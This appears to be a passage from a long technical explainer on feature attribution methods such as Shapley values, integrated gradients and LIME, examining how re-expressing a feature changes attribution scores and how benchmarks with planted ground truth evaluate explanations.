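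Background rows give a very different result. If x₂ is one unit above its average, x₁ is a million units above its own, so the local score of x₁ is 10¹² and that of x₂ is 1. Covert and colleagues note that, under background sampling, SAGE may give perfectly correlated features different scores. In return, a feature that the model ignores always gets zero.

Averaging over matching rows can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores, as the y squared example showed. Suppose the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, both are normally distributed, and x₁ has a variance of 1. If their correlation is ρ, then x₂ gets a share of ρ²/2. A correlation of 0.8 gives it 0.32, and a perfect correlation gives it 0.5.

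Because linked columns get equal scores, an analyst can also change a score by adding a column. Replacing x with exp(x) in the model x³ + w leaves that column's share at 12.5, but if the table holds both x and exp(x), each gets 6.25. In the model x³ × w, adding exp(x) also raises w's share, from 256.25 to 308.3. The combined share of x and exp(x) is then 416.7, less than x got without the extra column.

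A common case of this problem is a categorical feature such as marital status, which many programs split into several yes-or-no columns. The split loses no information, but it changes the number of features in the Shapley formula. Analysts often add up the columns' scores to get a score for marital status, but Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally wrong. They instead treat the columns as one feature and reveal them together, which restores the original score.

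One study compared summing the Shapley values of a categorical feature's columns with treating those columns as one feature. It used census data and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with four categorical features. Education was important under the first procedure but not the second, and the ranking of the features changed in 10% of cases.

### Exact scores and estimates

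The invariance applies to exact Shapley values. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so programs often use only a sample of them. Programs also have to estimate the average output for each subset, and these estimates may depend on whether the column holds x, x cubed or exp(x).

Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) ran into this problem with a model of a loaded beam in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. They wanted to know which of six inputs determine whether the tip of the beam moves by more than 6.6 centimetres. Since no two simulated beams had the same value for any input, they used nearest neighbours instead of exact matches. But the stiffness of the material typically varied by about 12 billion pascals, and one side of the beam's cross-section by about 6 millimetres.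 So when stiffness was among the known inputs, it almost entirely determined which beams counted as neighbours, even if their dimensions were quite different. With ordinary sampling, the estimates for three of the inputs appeared badly biased.

To solve this, they rescaled every input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The invariance theorem guarantees that rescaling does not change the exact scores, so any change in the estimates comes from the choice of neighbours. The rescaling seemed to reduce the error significantly.

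Rescaling a single column doesn't change which of its values are closest to each other, but applying a nonlinear function can. Among the values 0, 1.1 and 2, the nearest neighbour of 1.1 is 2. Their exponentials are 1, 3.00 and 7.39, so in the exp(x) column the nearest neighbour of the row with x = 1.1 is the row with x = 0.

An estimate of Shapley values can be the same for x, x cubed and exp(x) and still be wrong. TreeSHAP, a standard program for tree-based models, has a version that estimates the averages it needs from the number of training rows in each branch. Those counts don't change when a feature is replaced by an increasing function of it and the tree's thresholds are converted to match, so its scores don't either. In a test with five correlated features, Amoukou and colleagues found that the relative errors of TreeSHAP's five scores added up to 3.31 on average, compared with 0.90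 for their own estimator.

### The form of the feature

If x, x cubed and exp(x) all receive the score 12.5, that score can't be evidence that the model uses one of them and not the others, however accurately the analyst computes it. A Shapley value can help to show how much of the output is due to a feature, but not which form of the feature the model uses.

The variance share leaves out even more. When a model adds a term in x to an independent term in w, the share of x is the variance of its term. The model −x³ + w therefore also gives x a share of 12.5, although its output falls as x rises. So does any model of this form whose term in x takes the values −1, 0, 1 and 8 in a different order.

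Local scores are more informative when an analyst has many of them. In the model x³ + w, the scores of x at its four values are −3, −2, −1 and 6. They lie on a curve that gets steeper at the end when plotted against x, and on a straight line when plotted against x cubed. Each plot shows how the output varies with the feature on its axis. But the scores are the same four numbers in both, so they give no reason to choose one column over the other.

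### Small changes to a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods and models, a single local score does not reliably show which way the output moves when the feature changes a little. For these methods and models, a loan applicant whose income gets a positive score cannot safely conclude that a higher income would help.

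To see why, suppose x in the cube example can now take any value, while the background rows still contain −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Each row of the table describes a different term that could replace x³ in the model x³ + w.

| Term in x | Values at −1, 0, 1, 2 | Behaviour near x = 2 | Local score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | −1, 0, 1, 8 | Rises | 6 |
| Follows 32 − 12x from 1.5 to 2.5 | −1, 0, 1, 8 | Falls | 6 |
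| Stays at 8 from 1.5 to 2.5 | −1, 0, 1, 8 | Flat | 6 |
| x³ for positive x, −23x otherwise | 23, 0, 1, 8 | Rises | 0 |

The score is the term's value at 2 minus its average over the background rows. It doesn't depend on the values just beside 2, so a term can score 6 whether it is rising, falling or flat there. In the last row, the term matches x³ near 2, but the large value at −1 raises the average to 8, so the score drops to zero.

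The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average, as they did for house C. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's score depends only on that feature's term. SHAP, a widely used method for computing local Shapley values, has both properties when it fills in hidden features with values from background rows. Integrated gradients also has both, under mild conditions on the model.

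Suppose a user sees only the scores for one input and has to say whether the output rises or falls with a feature nearby. By the theorem, the user's worst-case probability of answering correctly among rising models and the same probability among falling models can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a probability of one half for each. The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with identical scores. The user can't tell them apart, so a greater chance of being right about one means a smaller chance of being right about the other.

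The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that the baseline includes some values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as is the case for neural networks of moderate size. Linear models are too limited for the theorem to apply, so users can tell from the scores which way the output moves. Outside knowledge also helps. For example, if a bank has built its model so that a higher income never lowers the output, the user can rule out models whose output falls as income rises.

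Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the worst case need not be rare. They consider the simple models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of these models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. The tasks included using the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and to find the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results suggest that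 the theorem matters in practice, at least for questions about small changes.

The theorem does not cover variance shares or SAGE, which describe a whole data set. It also does not cover local scores that average over matching rows, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for those. Amoukou and colleagues show with an example that such scores also reflect the model's behaviour far from the input. All the features are independent, and the model uses features 1 and 2 when feature 5 is negative and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input where feature 5 is negative, changing feature 3 does not affect the output. Feature 3 still gets a quarter of the score it would get if the model always used it, because it comes before feature 5 in half of all orders, and at that point there is still a 50% chance that feature 5 is positive.

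For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. They calculate that if a model's output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Far fewer runs are enough for the terms in the table. Between x = 1.9 and x = 2.1, x³ goes from 6.86 to 9.26, the falling term goes from 9.2 to 6.8, and the flat term stays at 8.

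## Gradients, baselines and linear approximations: scores that change

Running the model on nearby inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, measures how fast the output changes around one input. The gradient gives this rate exactly. For each feature, it is the slope of the output when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed.

A gradient measures how much a model's prediction changes per unit of a feature. Re-expressing the feature, for example as x cubed or exp(x), changes that unit, so the gradient changes even though every prediction stays the same.

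### The gradient

The cube model f(x) = x³ has slope 3x², which is 12 at x = 2. If the column holds u = x³, the model returns u and the slope is 1. If it holds v = exp(x), the model returns (ln v)³, whose slope is 3(ln v)²/v, or 12/7.389 ≈ 1.62 at the same point.

The chain rule of calculus links these numbers. Let z = t(x) be the new column. A small change in x changes z by dz/dx times as much, and the change in z then changes the output, so

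df/dx = (df/dz) × (dz/dx), and therefore df/dz = (df/dx) / (dz/dx).

| Column | Value at x = 2 | dz/dx | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| x cubed | 8 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| exp(x) | 7.389 | 7.389 | 1.62 | 12 |

The three slopes give about the same estimate of how much the output changes for any small change to the input. Moving x from 2 to 2.01 adds 0.01 to x, 0.1206 to x cubed and 0.0743 to exp(x). Multiplying each increase by its slope gives about 0.12, which is how much the output rises.

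Comparisons between features are less reliable because each slope depends on the feature's units. The house-price formula has a slope of 100 per square foot of living area and 20,000 per bathroom, so bathrooms rank first. If the table gives living area in thousands of square feet, its slope is 100,000 and living area ranks first.

A common remedy is to multiply each slope by the standard deviation of its column. This removes the effect of the column's unit, but not the effect of a nonlinear transformation. When x takes the four values −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standardised slopes at x = 2 are 13.4 for x, 3.5 for x cubed and 4.5 for exp(x).

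Even a slope of zero can become nonzero when the feature is transformed. At x = 0, the cube model has a slope of 0 with respect to x but 1 with respect to x cubed. The division in the chain rule fails there because dz/dx is also 0. An analyst who drops features with zero slope at this point would drop x but keep x cubed.

Rewriting a network's internal parameters instead of its input has the same effect. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied attention heads, which are components of transformer networks. A head multiplies two sets of weights together, so doubling one set and halving the other leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the gradient of the first set and doubles that of the second. Kim proves that such rescalings can put the heads in any order of gradient size. In one language model, a pruning procedure removed 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions.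 Four of the 22 differed, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Re-expressing the input changes the gradients with respect to it, but as Kim points out, rewriting the parameters does not, because those gradients depend only on the function.

*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) explains that a gradient depends on a metric, a rule for measuring the distance between two inputs. Taking partial derivatives in a column measures distance in that column's own units. If an analyst instead fixes one metric and converts it along with the data, the result no longer depends on the column. For the cube model, the analyst could always measure distance in x, and the slope per unit of distance would then be 12 in all three columns. The analyst still has to choose the metric, and the model's outputs don't determine that choice.

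### Gradient times input

People who work with linear models often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what contributed to a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes gradient times input as the natural counterpart for a neural network.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the score independent of the input's units. For house A, living area scores 118,000 dollars whether it is measured in square feet (1,180 × 100) or thousands of square feet (1.18 × 100,000).

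Changing the zero point still changes the score. Suppose a model returns twice the temperature in Celsius. At 10 degrees the slope is 2, so the score, slope times input, is 20. In Fahrenheit the same temperature is 50 and the slope is 2/1.8 = 1.11, so the score is 55.6.

Nonlinear functions change the score too, as the scores of 24, 8 and 12 show. If the column holds x to the power n, the score at x = 2 is 24/n, so an analyst can get any positive score by choosing n. The score of 8 for x cubed equals the output only because the formula, written in terms of x cubed, is a straight line through zero.

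### Integrated gradients with one feature

The gradient at one point can miss a large effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give a model whose output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is gradient times input.

They designed integrated gradients to fix this by adding up slopes along the whole line from baseline to input. If the baseline is x′ and the input is x, the score of feature i is

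(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope in feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

With one feature, the score must be f(x) − f(x′), because adding up the slopes gives the total change. For the cube model with baseline x = 0 and input x = 2, the score is 8. It is also 8 in the other columns, where the matching baselines are u = 0 and v = 1. The slopes differ between columns, but so do the distances from baseline to input, and the two differences cancel.

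### Integrated gradients with two features

The cancellation fails when features interact. In the model f = x³ × w, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (x = 0, w = 0) to 8 at the input (x = 2, w = 1), and the two scores must add up to 8.

In the x column, the straight path is x = 2α and w = α, with α going from 0 to 1. The slope in x is 3x²w = 12α³ and x changes by 2, so x scores 2 × ∫12α³ dα = 6. The slope in w is x³ = 8α³ and w changes by 1, so w scores ∫8α³ dα = 2.

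In the x cubed column, the model is u × w and the path is u = 8α, w = α, with α going from 0 to 1. The slope in u is α, which averages 1/2 along the path, and u increases by 8, so u scores 4. The slope in w is 8α, which averages 4, and w increases by 1, so w also scores 4.

In the exp(x) column, the path is v = 1 + 6.389α and w = α. The score of w is the average of (ln v)³ along the path, which is 3.25, leaving 4.75 for v.

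| Column used for x | x at the halfway point | w at the halfway point | Score of x | Score of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| x cubed | 1.59 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| exp(x) | 1.43 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 3.25 |

The scores differ because a path that is straight in x³ is curved in x, so the two paths pass through different inputs at their halfway points. For each rise in x³, x gets credit in proportion to the value of w at that point on the path. On the path that is straight in x, most of the rise in x³ comes late, when w is already large, so x gets most of the credit. A proof in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the same relationship, in which scores for a path in transformed features equal the scores for that path converted back to the original features.

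Other columns give different splits. When the column is x to the ninth power, x scores 2 and w scores 6, the reverse of their scores when the column is x itself. The score of x approaches 0 as the power increases and 8 as the power approaches 0.

The scores depend on the path's route through the inputs, not on its speed. If the analyst replaces both x and w with their cubes, the path covers the same inputs as the straight path in x and w, so the scores are again 6 and 2.

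The Shapley value with the same baseline averages over two paths along the edges. The path that raises x first gives all 8 to w, because x³ × w stays at zero while w is zero. The path that raises w first gives all 8 to x, so each gets 4 on average. Re-expressing x stretches the edges but keeps them straight, so the split is 4 and 4 in every column.

### The case for the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that each path yields a different attribution method. They defend the straight line as the simplest path and the one that treats symmetric features equally. They also require a method to give identical scores to two networks whose outputs match on every input, and integrated gradients meets this requirement. The requirement doesn't cover re-expressing x as u = x³, because f(x) = x³ and g(u) = u are different functions of different inputs.

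In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying a given set of conditions. They also prove that, for each of several other sets of conditions, it is the only method within a certain class that satisfies them.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove a result of this kind with proportionality as one of its conditions. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the feature values. Their example is (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1, where the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. They find the integrated gradients scores a bit more principled.

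Whether the output depends on the sum of the features depends on what the columns hold. If the first column holds x₁ cubed, the model is no longer a function of the sum of its two columns, so the condition doesn't apply, and integrated gradients gives attributions of 157 and 59. The uniqueness proofs therefore single out the straight path for columns that someone has already chosen, but provide no basis for choosing the columns.

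### Affine scale invariance

Another condition in that proof is affine scale invariance, the earlier requirement about units and zero points. Under its definition, the analyst converts the input, the model and the baseline together.

In the temperature model, integrated gradients gives the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit only if the baseline is the same temperature. With a baseline of 0 degrees Celsius and an input of 10, the score is 10 × 2 = 20. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 32 and 50, and the score is 18 × 1.11 = 20. If the analyst keeps the number 0 as the baseline after switching to Fahrenheit, the baseline is −17.8 degrees Celsius and the score is 55.6.

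Sundararajan and Najmi show that integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline both meet this requirement. Integrated gradients meets it because multiplying a column by a constant and adding another constant keeps straight paths straight. Cubing one column bends them, which is why the split for x³ × w changed.

### Zero and the mean as baselines

People easily forget to convert the baseline because many programs default to 0. In the exp(x) column, no real x corresponds to 0, and the cube model's output falls without limit as v approaches 0, so the exact score is infinite.

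Most programs approximate the integral from the slope at a limited number of points, so their output may not reveal the problem. With 50 equal steps and the slope taken at the middle of each, the score at x = 2 is about 55. With 500 steps it is about 225. Both look like ordinary scores, but the integral has no value for them to approximate.

Even when 0 matches a possible input, that input can differ between versions of the column. The table shows house C's living-area score with a baseline of 0 in four versions.

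| Column | Living area that 0 stands for | Score of living area ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Square feet | 0 sq ft | 261,000 |
| Logarithm of square feet | 1 sq ft | 260,900 |
| Logarithm of thousands of square feet | 1,000 sq ft | 161,000 |
| Standardised living area | 1,510 sq ft, the mean | 110,000 |

"Zero baseline" describes a number in a column, so a reader who doesn't know the column can't tell which houses the analyst compared.

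The mean is a popular alternative, but it has its own problem. Take f = x³ + w again, with x equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2. At x = 2, the score of x is 8 minus the baseline value of x³.

| Column averaged | Mean of the column | Matching value of x | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.88 |
| x cubed | 2 | 1.26 | 6 |
| exp(x) | 2.87 | 1.05 | 6.83 |

The model here has no interactions, so the score depends on the baseline but not on the path. The score of 6 matches the Shapley value computed from all the background rows because the model is linear in x cubed.

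Some baselines carry over when a feature is transformed. With an odd number of rows, the median row stays the median under any increasing function. With an even number, many programs average the two middle values, and cubing that average generally gives a different baseline from averaging the cubes.

An analyst can also choose a baseline by its output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the model's output is close to zero. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) uses an input for which a classifier's probabilities are spread as evenly as possible over the classes. Both criteria depend only on outputs, so an input that meets them in one column also meets them in another. But several inputs may qualify, and Tan searches by following gradients, which could lead to different inputs in different columns.

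### The constant-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) studied the problem of the zero point experimentally in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and made the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy.

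The gradient was the same in both networks, since adding a constant doesn't change a slope. Gradient times input differed because a pixel with the value 0 always scores zero, and those pixels are black in the first network and white in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed too, because that baseline is a black image in the first network and a white one in the second. With a black image as the baseline in both networks, the scores matched.

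The researchers then added a different constant to each pixel, in a pattern of checkered boxes. The boxes appeared in the heatmaps for gradient times input and for every integrated-gradients baseline they tried, including the black image. They also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would make gradient times input produce a chosen pattern for a particular digit. They concluded that a transformation that has no effect on the model's predictions should not change the explanation, a requirement they call input invariance.

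The experiment is strong evidence that a careless baseline can produce a misleading explanation, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients itself, because the scores changed only when the baseline in the second network represented a different image. Tan repeated the uniform shift and found that moving the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original explanation.

Tan reports that this didn't work for a cross-shaped shift, which differs between pixels. That conflicts with the formula, because moving the input and the baseline together leaves x − x′ and the slopes along the path unchanged, provided the network cancels the shift exactly. The network may not have done so. A convolutional layer, for example, reuses the same constants across the whole image and can't always cancel a shift that varies between pixels.

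Later work extended the idea to transformations other than shifts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) consider models whose predictions stay the same when the input is transformed, for example when a heartbeat recording moves in time. They test whether the attribution scores move with the recording. Their guarantees for feature attribution also depend on restrictions on the baseline.

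### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a way to explain any classifier without gradients by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near one input. LIME creates artificial inputs, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs close to the one being explained. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

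Three of these steps depend on the scale of the column.

The first reason LIME's scores change is sampling. According to its documentation, LIME perturbs a numerical feature by drawing from a normal distribution and rescaling the draw to the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The four values of exp(x) have a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 2.75, so about 15% of the rescaled draws are negative. These match no real x, and the cube model can't take their logarithm.

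The second is the distance weighting. The inputs x = 1 and x = 3 are equally far from x = 2, but their cubes are 7 and 19 away from 8, so the lower neighbour gets more weight in the x cubed column. Units can also matter, as they did for the nearest neighbours of the loaded beams. According to the manual for iml, another implementation distributed through the R Project, the original scale of the features may influence the distances and therefore the results.

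The third is the linear coefficient, which is a slope per unit of the column. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a continuous form of this version of LIME has the same expected result as SmoothGrad when both use the same noise. The continuous form samples from a normal distribution around the input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For the cube model at x = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each column, the expected result is 15 in x, 1 in x cubed and 1.62 in exp(x).

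By default, however, LIME sorts each numerical feature in a table into four bins with equal numbers of training rows, rather than using the raw values. It then fits a linear model to variables that record only whether each artificial input is in the same bin as the input being explained. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what this version computes.

| Step | Without bins | With bins |
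|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draws values on the column's scale | Picks a bin at random, then draws a value inside it on the column's scale |
| Distance weights | Use distance on the column's scale | Count the features that are in a different bin |
| Coefficient | Change in output per unit of the column | Difference in output between this bin and the others |

Binning removes most of the dependence on scale. An increasing function keeps the rows in order, so each row stays in its bin, apart from small effects when a boundary falls between two rows. Suppose the four values of x in the model x³ + w each have their own bin, with no spread within a bin. The coefficient of x at x = 2 is the average cube in its bin, 8, minus the average cube in the other three bins, 0, so it is 8 whether the column holds x, x cubed or exp(x).

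Sampling within each bin still depends on the column's scale. If a bin runs from x = 1 to x = 2 and the program draws values evenly across it, the cube model's average output is 3.75 when the column holds x, 4.5 when it holds x cubed and 4.33 when it holds exp(x). LIME instead draws from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, so its averages differ from these, but they vary with the column's scale for the same reason.

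This stability comes with a loss of detail. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation depends only on the bins that contain the input, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation even if the model's outputs for them differ. Moving the bin edges can also change the explanation, and Patel measured such changes in SHAP and LIME on the income model.

In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used ordinary distance instead of the count of differing bins. For linear models, the explanation's coefficients were proportional to the model's slopes, but some choices of neighbourhood width made an important feature disappear from the explanation. Since that width is a distance on the column's scale, a width that works for x may fail for exp(x).

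### When a slope per unit is the right answer

A change in scores is not a good reason to reject all these methods. A car's speed is meaningful even though the number is different in miles and kilometres per hour.

Suppose the owner of house A is planning an extension and wants to know how much each extra square foot adds to the predicted price. The gradient, 100 dollars, fully answers this. An economist may instead want the effect of a 1% increase in living area. The slope in the logarithm of living area is 118,000, so the answer is about 1,180 dollars. Both questions are about the same model, but the natural column is living area for the first and its logarithm for the second. A Shapley value is the same in both columns and would not reliably answer either question.

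The column that suits the reader may differ from the one the model takes as input. Ribeiro and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation may need different variables from the model's own, and that the right choice depends on the audience.

The unit of the output also matters. *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. The baseline is the mean of a group of training scans, and each brain region's score is in years of predicted age. If a region has a score of 2, the method attributes to it a two-year increase in the prediction relative to that baseline. A reader can understand this score without knowing the unit of the region's thickness, although the split between regions still depends on the integration path.

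Sometimes the path also has a meaning. Sundararajan and Najmi note that when the baseline is a black image, the intermediate inputs of integrated gradients are versions of the picture at different intensities. The Shapley value instead mixes black pixels with the picture's pixels, which can produce much less realistic inputs. The straight path is a sensible choice for someone who wants to know how the output builds up as a picture brightens.

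A slope is no better than a Shapley value as evidence about which form of a feature the model uses. The defence also doesn't justify ranking features with unrelated units, such as square feet and bathrooms, unless the analyst can explain why comparing one unit of each is fair.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them. They discuss choices such as the baseline, the path and the distribution of artificial inputs. A report on the cube model that lists "zero baseline, straight path" is still incomplete, because that phrase describes different comparisons in x and in exp(x). Adding the name and unit of each column removes the ambiguity.

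## Checking an explanation against a planted feature

Naming each column and its unit makes an attribution score readable, but it doesn't show that the score is right. To test that, researchers plant a feature by building the data or the model themselves, so they know which features matter before they run any explanation method. They then check explanations against this knowledge, the ground truth.

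Suppose an experimenter builds a model that returns x cubed, and the explanation names x. The two are equally correct descriptions of the function, although a strict marker would call x wrong. The mark should therefore depend on what the answer key records and which columns the table contains.

### Three kinds of ground truth

An answer key can record which columns the model uses, how much each column contributes to the output, or the slope of the output with respect to each column. For the cube model at x = 2, with x = 0 as the baseline, the keys are as follows.

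| Column in the table | Columns used | Contribution | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | The only one | 8 | 12 |
| x cubed | The only one | 8 | 1 |
| exp(x) | The only one | 8 | 1.62 |

The experimenter may have written the answer key from the formula "return u", with u = x cubed, while the explanation method worked on a column of x. This doesn't matter if the key lists columns, or if it lists contributions and the baseline is converted too. But a key that lists gradients would contain 1, the slope in u, so a method that correctly computed the slope in x as 12 would be marked wrong.

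Published benchmarks use all three. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of inputs as the key. Its network counts pixels to find the most common colour in an image, and the key is the set of all pixels in the coloured patches.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) use contributions as the answer key. They generate 2,000 random formulas, each a sum of terms, and take the value of each term as its contribution. When a term contains two features, they add the explanation's scores for both before comparing them with the term's contribution. To give the scores a common meaning, they add back the average that SHAP's scores are measured from and multiply LIME's coefficients by the feature values. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023),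 they criticise earlier tests for using the coefficients of a linear model as the answer key. In the house-price formula, the coefficient of living area is 100, but its contribution to house C's price is 261,000 dollars.

According to Carmichael and Scheirer, Riccardo Guidotti's 2021 benchmark, SENECA, uses the gradient as ground truth for tabular data. They object that a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution. The reverse happens in the cube model at x = −1, where the slope is 3 and the contribution is −1. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) still used SENECA, and it also tests methods on data sets whose ground truth is only a ranking of the features.

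*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses gradient times input as the answer key for two nonlinear tasks. For the cube model, that product was 24, 8 or 12, depending on the column. The key uses the gradients of the function that generated the data. Plain gradient times input, computed on the trained network, had a rank correlation with the key of only 0.40 on one task and 0.43 on the other. Both use the same formula, so the gap comes from differences between the network's gradients and those of the original function.

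Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use a measure similar to the gradient. They divide each feature's range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal steps, lower one feature by one step, and record how much the model's output falls.

This key also depends on whether the table contains x or x cubed. In the model x³ + w at x = 0.5, lowering x by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.0074, while lowering w by 0.01 reduces it by 0.01, so x gets 42% of the total. If the table contains x cubed instead, lowering either column by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.01, and each gets 50%. The two keys would agree only if the experimenter converted the 0.01 step in x to a 0.0074 step in x cubed, while still lowering w by 0.01.

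The choice of key can also determine which method scores highest. Over one small step, the change in output is almost exactly the gradient times the step. In the tabular test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the gradient scored 0.980 out of 1 for similarity to the key, while Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, scored 0.601 and came fifth of six methods. In the tests by Carmichael and Scheirer, where the key was the contribution, SHAP came first. On three real tabular data sets, its average cosine distance from the key (0 means the same direction) was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. The studies also used different models, but it isn't surprising that a method does well when it measures the same quantity as the key.

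### Making sure that the model uses the planted feature

A trained model may not use a feature planted in its data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a case where the importance scores built into a synthetic data set disagree with the trained model's behaviour. An explanation judged against such scores may do poorly even if it describes the model correctly.

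Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that correctly left out the central objects would have been marked wrong, because the answer key listed them as relevant. To avoid this problem, they set the weights of their colour-counting network by hand.

A language model may likewise fail to follow a planted instruction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants override rules in 86 test cases and checks whether five models follow them. The smallest model followed 33.7% of the rules, while the other four followed between 88.4% and 96.5%.

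Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers that includes this check. The experimenter plants certain words as shortcuts to the right label, verifies that the trained model uses them, and only then sees whether the explanation ranks those words near the top.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to force a model to use a planted feature. In their running example, the feature is a watermark on X-ray images. Adding the watermark to every image with cancer isn't enough, because a model can still ignore it and diagnose from the medical signs.

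They prevent this by changing the labels first. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so nothing in the original image helps predict them. They then add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model that gets nearly all the labels right must be using the watermark. With 200 test images, a model that didn't use it would have less than one chance in a trillion of reaching 95% accuracy.

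The key has to include every place where a watermark could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image from the empty space at the top. An explanation that highlights this space is correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, after reassigning the labels at random and planting one of five changes, such as blur or a watermark. About 70 of them passed 95% accuracy. In those networks, nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the region that the planted change could affect. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have scored 40%.

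Their key shows where the information is, but not the form in which the network uses it. The correct region would be the same whether the network responded to the watermark's brightness, the cube of its brightness or its edges.

### Relevance as functional dependence

Afchar and colleagues also use a set of features as ground truth, but define it separately for each input. An input's label depends functionally on a set of features if every possible input with the same values for those features has the same label. The relevant features are the smallest such set. For example, if every input with x₁ = 1 is blue, then x₁ alone is enough to explain why one of those inputs is blue, even if other inputs need two or three features.

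The definition depends only on whether values are equal, so replacing x with x cubed leaves the relevant set unchanged. But the smallest set may not be unique. In a table with both x and x cubed, either column alone is enough. Afchar and colleagues left such cases out of their tests because most methods do not handle several correct answers well.

The 2021 test had 1,000 tasks in which each label depends on one feature and 1,000 in which a label can depend on several. The inputs had between 2 and 11 features. Each task started from a few points labelled 0 or 1, and each point had neighbours with the opposite label only in the direction of its relevant features. Each point then became a small cloud so that the methods could compute gradients. Most methods explained the exact probability of each label, not a trained network, so training errors could not affect their results.

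The table shows how often some of the methods found exactly the right set.

| Method | One relevant feature | One relevant feature, and the method knows this | Several possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, averaging over matching inputs | 100% | 100% | 74.3% |
| SHAP with mean replacement | 23.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gradient | 33.5% | 87.8% | 26.5% |
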